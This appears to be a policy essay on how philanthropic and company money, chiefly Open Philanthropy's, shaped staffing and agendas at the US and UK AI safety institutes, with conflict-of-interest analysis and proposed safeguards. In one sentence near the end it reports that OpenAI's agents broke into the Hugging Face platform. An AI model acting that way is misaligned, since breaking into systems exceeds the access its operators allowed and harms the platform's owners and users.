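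The ties are easier to see among organisations. The first report lists five former employers of the research team, and Open Philanthropy had funded three of them: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other two were DeepMind and Microsoft. The report does not give the number of people from each. By the end of October the Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, at least four of them grantees: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, RAND and the testing team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The RAND group that contributed included Jeff Alstott, who was helping the White House with its executive order at about the same time.

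Since then the leadership has come more from government and companies. In mid-2026 the interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung gave up her full-time posts in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

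The head of office for Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is a former Open Philanthropy fellow, according to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*. That job is outside the British institute, but it is closer to political decisions than most jobs inside it.

### The allegations of 2023

The Citizens published its findings just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, and Byline Times ran a version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The article argued that technology companies and effective altruists had together shifted British policy towards a distant apocalypse and away from the harms AI was already causing. It asked why the government had chosen people backed by so much effective altruist money instead of researchers with a different outlook.

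That was a fair question, and the government has never properly explained how it picked its first advisers. The timing also gave critics some support. In a hearing published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Lords committee observed that the government had stressed the opportunities of AI in March 2023 and shifted towards safety and risk once the Taskforce existed. But the prime minister could have set up the Taskforce because he was already worried about the risks, in which case its staff did not cause the shift.

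The Citizens supported its claims about money better than its claims about influence. Byline wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million, which is probably misleading, because large grants to a professor normally pay for students, computers and other research costs. Byline also noted that Christiano was a director of Ought, a nonprofit that had taken $5 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but this has no obvious bearing on why Britain wanted Christiano's advice. Google had given Bengio's institute, Mila, $10 million since 2016, about four times Open Philanthropy's grant, so if donations determined Bengio's views, Google's should have influenced him more.

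The Taskforce also considered present harms. On the day Byline published its article, the Taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on machine learning ethics at Twitter, would help it evaluate AI's effects on society. Societal harm was one of four subjects of the demonstrations it planned for the summit, along with misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

The science department did not respond to Byline's questions, but said publicly that all appointments followed its normal policy on conflicts of interest. It gave its fullest explanation in a letter to the Lords committee from its most senior official, Munby (2023), who had reviewed Hogarth's investments and agreed steps to deal with each one. She refused to publish the agreement because it was commercially sensitive. The letter covered only Hogarth's financial and business interests, and neither it nor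 the general policy addressed the charge that a philanthropic network was shaping the Taskforce. The known steps to manage Christiano's conflicts in Washington likewise concerned only AI companies.

### Companies and donors as partners

Outside money also reaches the British institute's research programmes, though much of it comes from AI companies. The largest of these programmes, the Alignment Project, pays researchers outside the institute to work on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners.

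The philanthropic and private partners include Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The announcement doesn't name Open Philanthropy or say how much each partner gave. So Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy indirectly paid White House staff, is a more visible partner of the British institute than Moskovitz.

The programme received more than 800 applications and funded 60. Staff at the British institute helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, while the institute still listed him as a member of its advisory board. Bengio may well have had no part in the decision, but this is a more specific conflict than most of those The Citizens found.

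A smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate national body that the government announced in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises funding of up to £300 million. The government is putting in £100 million, and the companies are providing the other £200 million as credits and access to models rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Credits cost the companies less than their list price, so the £300 million figure overstates what the lab's funders are spending.

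The company ties look more troubling than the philanthropic ones because Britain tests these companies' models and can't force them to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access to models before release.

Parliament, too, has recently worried more about companies. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, questioned Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA and Anthropic are both partners in the Alignment Project.

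### Canada and Japan

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, but there is much less evidence about who works for them.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so its annual budget is fairly close to the American one. Part of its research runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The programme's two directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, are professors in Montreal and Toronto, and both count as unknown. The Canadian institute and CIFAR also support Britain's Alignment Project.

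Japan put its institute inside an existing government technology agency in February 2024. The first director, Akiko Murakami, had worked for IBM and the insurer Sompo Japan, and she also counts as unknown. Much of the institute's early work was writing guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems. Writing such guides doesn't require hiring many of the few people who have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

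The European Union's AI Office would be a more important comparison, since it can demand information from AI developers and fine them. But it seems to publish too little about its staff's earlier careers for anyone to count their ties to philanthropic funding.

### Money, scarcity and networks

| | United States | Britain | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | $10–15 million a year | £66 million a year | C$50 million over five years | Unclear |
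| Known hiring routes | Federal jobs, loans, guest researchers | Temporary posts by exception, secondments | University researchers through CIFAR | First director from industry |
| Identified people with ties | 3 of 9, to early 2025 | 4 of 16 in 2023, including advisers | Too few to count | Too few to count |
| Agenda | Misuse tests, standards, Chinese AI | Misuse tests, alignment, control, effects on society | Research on AI risks | Evaluation guidance |

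The US and British shares (33 and 25 per cent) are too close, and the numbers of people too small, to show a real difference. The shares also cover different kinds of people, since almost half of the British group were advisers.

Still, the British case is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors' subsidies brought these people into government. If the US institute had turned to staff whom donors would pay for because its budget was tight, Britain should have had far fewer people with ties to those donors, since it had £100 million and could pay its own staff. But it chose one of the same people and worked with several of the same organisations. A shortage of expertise explains this more easily, because few groups were testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded many of them.

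However, Britain is only a partly independent test. Christiano advised the British before he worked for the Americans, so US officials may have treated his place on the British board as a recommendation. Britain also recruited through personal contacts. In October 2023 Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". That is a sensible way to recruit in a small field, but it favours friends of people already inside. The British case is therefore strong evidence against the importance of subsidised salaries, but only weak evidence against the selection claim, that donors or their allies influenced whom the government chose.

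Donors still matter when experts are scarce, because their earlier grants helped determine which experts both governments could choose from. That may have influenced the institutes' agendas. The British institute studies whether AI systems could escape human control, a subject central to Open Philanthropy's interest in AI, and has done so more consistently than the US institute. The foundation could have encouraged this work without paying the British government. Officials may have adopted the priority from the experts they hired, or they may already have held it and hired those experts because of it.

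Britain would be the easiest country to investigate further because the Civil Service Commission publishes names, so the careers of the 15 people appointed in 2025 could be compared with grant records. If a scarcity of experts was the main cause, the share with ties should have fallen since 2023 as companies and universities trained more people to test frontier models. If the share stayed the same even as the pool of experts without ties grew, personal networks would look more important.

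## Is it legitimate for private donors to build government expertise?

Donors have a good case for training experts whom a government may later hire, but a weaker one for paying people who already do government work. Open Philanthropy's critics object that its main donor stood to profit from AI policy, that it promoted a narrow view of AI's risks, and that voters could not remove it. The profit objection is the easiest to understand but the hardest to prove, because it depends on whether the policies helped Anthropic.

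### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The argument about conflict of interest has four premises:

1. Dustin Moskovitz held a valuable stake in Anthropic.
2. His foundation paid organisations whose staff and former staff went on to work in government.
3. Those people supported policies that made Anthropic more valuable.
4. Nobody should make public policy in which the person who funds their work has a financial interest.

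There is little doubt about the stake or the grants. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and that year he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The $500 million figure is second-hand and best treated as a rough estimate.

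The stake would be about 5 per cent of Moskovitz's fortune. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders at $37.8 billion and calls this nearly four times his wealth, which implies that he has about $10 billion. His foundation has also given more than $580 million to AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), so if he was trying to raise the value of his shares, he spent more than they were worth.

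Rules on conflicts of interest don't depend on motive. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case even if she is honest and the shares are a small part of her savings. Open Philanthropy also had a family connection to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported in February that he had joined the company himself.

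The transfer means Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from the shares. It did not end the connection, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, far above its 2025 value. If the charity has kept the shares, they are probably worth well over $500 million now.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight relies on the fourth premise. He told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Horizon replied that its many donors have varied views and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". This is a good answer to the concern that donors give the fellows orders, but it doesn't answer Stretton's objection, which would apply even to a fellow who had never heard from a donor.

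Ben Buchanan replied that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the White House. He also told the Washington Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Even if all of this is true, it also leaves open whether he was working on a policy that affected Moskovitz's shares.

Taken literally, though, Stretton's rule would exclude most professors on loan from large universities, since some donor to the university will have an interest in almost any policy. A more workable rule would apply only when one donor supplies most of an organisation's money and owns a large stake in a company that the policy affects. Buchanan's think tank, CSET, met both conditions from early 2021. Under this rule, the White House should at least have disclosed the connection when Buchanan worked on AI policy, even though the government was reimbursing his pay.

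### Did the policies help Anthropic?

The Examiner's main example is the restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China. Buchanan was one of its chief designers. Two of Horizon's published profiles describe fellows who worked on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted another fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no response. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls it had inherited, but the administration rescinded the rule.

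Chip controls could help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. But OpenAI, Google and every other American developer would get the same benefits, so the controls would not help Anthropic against its closest rivals. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is right that American firms are not short of high-end chips, the extra supply is worth little. The first controls also date from October 2022, when Anthropic had no product on the market, and national security officials had their own reasons to want them. The controls probably did help Anthropic a little, but it seems unlikely that they exist for that reason.

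David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a broader charge about safety rules in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this "a convenient line" for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

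Sacks's charge has a real mechanism behind it, because complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing rules that apply only to the largest training runs, as Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine argued in 2023. The mechanism hardly applies to the institute, because its tests are voluntary.

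Most of the people in this quarrel had money at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal to Sacks that quoted Vice President Vance in support. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks was a major technology investor. After the New York Times examined his roles as investor and government official, he said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, according to Michigan Public (2025).

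Events in 2026 make the capture theory look weaker. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and put export controls on two of its models for about two weeks. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that the White House also opposed the company's plan to offer its Mythos model to about 120 companies instead of 50. The export controls matched an idea on Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 list, but the government used them against Anthropic, in which his foundation's main donor had invested.

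Some people at Anthropic may still have hoped to gain from regulation, since companies can misjudge what a government will do with new powers. Anthropic has also benefited from the institute. During the dispute over export controls, it quoted the institute's researchers praising Anthropic's safeguards. But Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to early testing and could benefit in the same way.

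The third premise is therefore unproven for policy in general, but the worry is more serious for the institute's own tests. If a fellow whose salary came from Moskovitz's foundation had tested an Anthropic model before 2025, Moskovitz would have had a personal interest in the result. There is no evidence that this happened, but NIST has never published the information that would rule it out.

### One funder's view of risk

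Critics who complain about narrowness start from the foundation's large share of the money for AI policy careers. They add that the foundation favoured people who worry about catastrophe, and that a government has limited time, money and staff for AI. If they are right on all these points, bias, jobs and privacy will get less attention than they would have without the foundation.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most careful support for the claim about like-minded people. They studied four places where people in AI safety meet and form their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of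 producing knowledge.

The researchers describe building the community and doing the research as reinforcing each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads its recommended books and forums, and chooses a career on that basis. The student takes a job building language models and reads papers on the same forums about how to make the models safer. Members of the community now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which the researchers think guarantees it a continuing say in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which describes the study as an ethnography, notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of a monoculture.

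That fits the way people in this network found jobs for one another, but it is not evidence that other work lost out. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded the parallel field of AI ethics, which focuses on harms AI already causes, so they could not compare the two. AI ethics may be just as closed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the two fields as separate silos, and both groups have to maintain such a separation for it to last. The community also did not depend on a single donor. Ahmed and colleagues partly credited its growth in 2022 to Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

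*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, endorsing an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's intellectual roots lie partly in eugenics. It also objects that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. An idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true, so the argument about eugenics has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The objection about deliberation is stronger, because the public will bear the risks that these frameworks accept.

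The field has broadened somewhat. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field responded to charges of ideological homogeneity by taking in technical governance and system safety, the study of how a whole organisation or process can fail. Both differ from work on discrimination or wages.

Cari Tuna responds that donors should specialise. She told the Associated Press, in an interview run by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that bias and job disruption deserve attention but that her foundation's "comparative advantage" lies elsewhere. This is reasonable for one donor among many, but less reassuring when that donor has funded so much of the field, because specialisation only works if somebody else covers the rest.

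Philanthropic funding for AI safety is more likely to have crowded out attention to other AI issues than money for them. Without its AI programme, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money on malaria or farm animals, so its grants are unlikely to have taken any away from research on bias. Attention is scarcer, because a senator who holds one hearing on AI in a month can't give the same hearing to both pathogens and hiring software. The fellows in Congress in 2023 could well have drawn attention away from other issues, though nobody has identified a bill on bias or privacy that failed because of them. The institute dropped bias from its agenda on President Trump's instructions.

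Some evidence suggests that the fellows disagree among themselves. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. The source was unnamed and based this on socialising with the fellows, but anyone can read the essays. Still, the fellows could disagree about whether AI might cause a catastrophe and all spend their time on that subject. Readers could better judge whether the fellows' work is narrow if Horizon published what each fellow worked on and how many worked on labour, privacy or discrimination.

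In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that one grantee, the British Centre for the Governance of AI, "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counts unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics on the left say the same network of grantees ignores those subjects.

Another kind of narrowness is harder to detect, because an official whose advisers all come from one community may never learn which questions those advisers don't ask. Even *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, suggests that by building its own institutions the field shed academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't share the field's assumptions.

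### Influence that voters cannot remove

Rob Reich developed the fullest version of the third objection before he joined the institute. The Philanthropist's *Book Review* (2019) explains the argument of his book *Just Giving* in some detail.

Reich argues that large gifts are not purely private, because the state subsidises them. A donor who pays tax at 35 per cent and deducts a gift of $1 million saves $350,000, which the government must raise from other people or do without. The public is therefore entitled to ask what it gets in return. The usual answer is that charity helps the poor, but a 2007 study he cites found that at most a third of American giving went to their needs. Reich sees some merit in the claims that charity is efficient and that it supports a variety of causes, but he doesn't think either is enough to justify a subsidy that favours the rich.

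Foundations are particularly odd in a democracy because, unlike companies and politicians, they can't lose customers or elections when they do a bad job. Reich called them "plutocratic" in *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his reply to critics in Boston Review.

Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can be legitimate, because the same freedom lets them do things that governments and markets rarely do. Elected governments favour the present, but a foundation can pay for a risky experiment whose results will take twenty years to appear, a role Reich calls "discovery", or protect people who are not yet born. He says a foundation stays within the discovery role when its ideas "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials". He also wants foundations to let grantees make their own decisions, and Giving Compass lists time limits and peer review among his proposed reforms.

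Open Philanthropy easily meets the conditions about risk and the long term. It began funding work on AI when most people thought the subject strange. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but could not win a majority vote and have no obvious market. Reich's view is similar, except that he expects the public to eventually have a say.

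That last condition is difficult to apply when donors pay for government expertise. When a foundation funds an experimental school, officials who owe it nothing can look at the results and decide whether to copy them. When it funds the advisers who tell officials whether its ideas are any good, it is funding both the ideas and some of the people who evaluate them. Training people before they enter government is less of a problem, since they then work for someone else and can change their minds. Paying them while they are in office is much harder to reconcile with Reich's condition. Most of the known ties at the institute involve training before government service.

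An experiment also has to end, so if agencies find Horizon's fellows useful, Congress should eventually pay for them. If donors are still paying in fifteen years, the programme will have become a permanent private subsidy for public staff, and "discovery" will no longer justify it.

Open Philanthropy's record on the independence of its grantees is mixed. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raised the problem of independence in Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, and Reich agreed that foundations can compromise the organisations they support, for example by claiming seats on their boards. Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017. No one has reported a similar arrangement at CSET, but an organisation that gets nearly all its money from one donor can tell what the donor likes without being instructed.

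Some of Reich's critics think he is too lenient. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, argues in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* that foundations' functions should not be left to the rich. Her alternatives include public grants awarded by citizens chosen by lot. Reich answered that the National Science Foundation already gives public grants, and that politicians interfere with them. The institute's history gives him some support. In February 2025 the administration set out to dismiss the institute's probationary employees, but it did not employ the testers at nonprofits such as METR.

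Others think Reich worries too much. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* compares foundations with federal judges, who are unelected but still respond to public opinion. Reich accepts that concern for reputation affects foundations but doesn't welcome it, because a foundation that fears embarrassment will avoid the risks that justify its existence. He would prefer more scrutiny from the press, but in AI policy Coefficient Giving also funds some of the press.

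Voters can remove some of a donor's influence. They replaced the Biden administration, and the new administration revoked the executive order, rewrote the institute's tasks and stopped it from publishing model reviews. Officials can also turn away any fellow. But voters can't change which experts are available to hire, because that depends on which careers somebody paid for ten years earlier.

### Was there an alternative?

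Berger's general defence is that philanthropy can act before government is ready. He told Smith that the American and British institutes have had "a hard time keeping and retaining staff", and that regulators could later hire the people his foundation supports. In 2024 he wrote that without the foundation's grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". Berger is defending his own organisation, but both countries did have a staff shortage, which low federal pay makes worse in the United States.

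Defenders add that if philanthropists withdrew, companies would take their place. That is plausible, since Microsoft, OpenAI and others were already helping to fund fellows in Congress in 2023. Anthropic has since committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits rather than government, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is almost nine times as many people as Horizon will have placed by the end of 2026 if it meets its target. Company leaders also spend directly on politics. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to a political group that fights state regulation of AI, The Information reported. That is about ten times what Horizon spent in 2024.

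It is better for a foundation with a small stake in one AI company to pay for government expertise than for the AI companies to do so, but taxpayers could also pay for it. In 2019, donors could fairly say that no government was going to train these people. By 2026, the British government had shown that a state can pay for such experts itself if it wants to, so people who still use this defence excuse Congress more than they should.

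The difference between philanthropic and company money is also shrinking. TNW points out that the next wave of donations will come largely from shares in AI companies. One estimate puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion. If they give away a tenth each year, that is $37 billion in annual donations. Some of that will probably pay for scrutiny of the same companies. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for such work would fall too.

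Berger insists that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". So far he is right, because most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook shares, and it could survive losing its main donor's whole Anthropic stake. But future funding may come from foundations that depend on Anthropic's founders and could not survive such a loss. Their conflict of interest would be much larger than the one critics described in 2023.

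### Which safeguards would help?

The cheapest reform is a public register of everyone who works in a federal agency while someone else pays them. Cruz asked the Department of Commerce for much the same list in 2024, but only for his committee. A useful register would give each person's post, dates and employer, and the share of the cost that the government repays. It would also need to name any donor who supplied more than, say, a tenth of the person's pay, since readers would learn very little from an entry that listed only "Georgetown University". Donor-advised funds would still hide some names. The register would also leave out people who took an ordinary federal job after a donor had paid for their training, and they account for most of the known ties at the institute.

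In November 2024, Cruz sought a harsher form of disclosure by asking Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that the centre had lobbied officials, was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British institute, and seemed to have helped shape NIST guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cites the centre several times. The centre was also a member of the American institute's consortium. Cruz described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

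It is fair to ask a foreign organisation that lobbies Congress to disclose both facts. But much of what Cruz listed was already public, including the centre's comments to agencies and its appearance at a Senate forum. The law is also poorly suited to this dispute, because it is about foreign control and Open Philanthropy is American. Registration would have disclosed that the centre is British, which the centre had not hidden. No investigation seems to have become public.

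Recusal works well for decisions about a particular company or grant. A person paid mainly by one donor could stay out of tests of any company in which that donor has a large stake, and out of contracts with the donor's other grantees. Recusal works badly for general policy, because a fellow who had to avoid every subject that interests Open Philanthropy would have no AI work left to do. Even narrow recusals are disruptive in a small office. Paul Christiano had to give up all model evaluations when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sacks's case suggests another limit, since his waivers did not end the argument about his investments, although they were public and gave his critics something definite to examine.

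Having several funders would reduce any one donor's power over a fellowship or think tank. Coefficient Giving (2025) said in a press release about its new name that it now works with multiple major donors instead of mainly one. Most of the money from the other donors has gone to global health, however, so this has probably changed little in AI policy. The donors would also need different financial interests. A fellowship with five funders who had all made their money at Anthropic would have the same conflict as a fellowship with one such funder. A strict cap on each donor's share could also make it harder to start new fields, which often begin with a single backer. If CSET had needed three large donors in 2019, it might never have opened.

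Higher public pay would help most, because it would remove the main reason for accepting outside money. Paying 30 specialists an extra $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, which is nearly half of the institute's annual allocation but less than Horizon spent in 2024. Congress would have to allow salaries above the normal federal limit, and other agencies would want the same exception. Better pay would also attract qualified people with no particular belief in the mission, making the office less dependent on one community. It would not train new specialists, but Congress could do that by copying its own cybersecurity scholarships, which pay for students' degrees in return for a period of government work.
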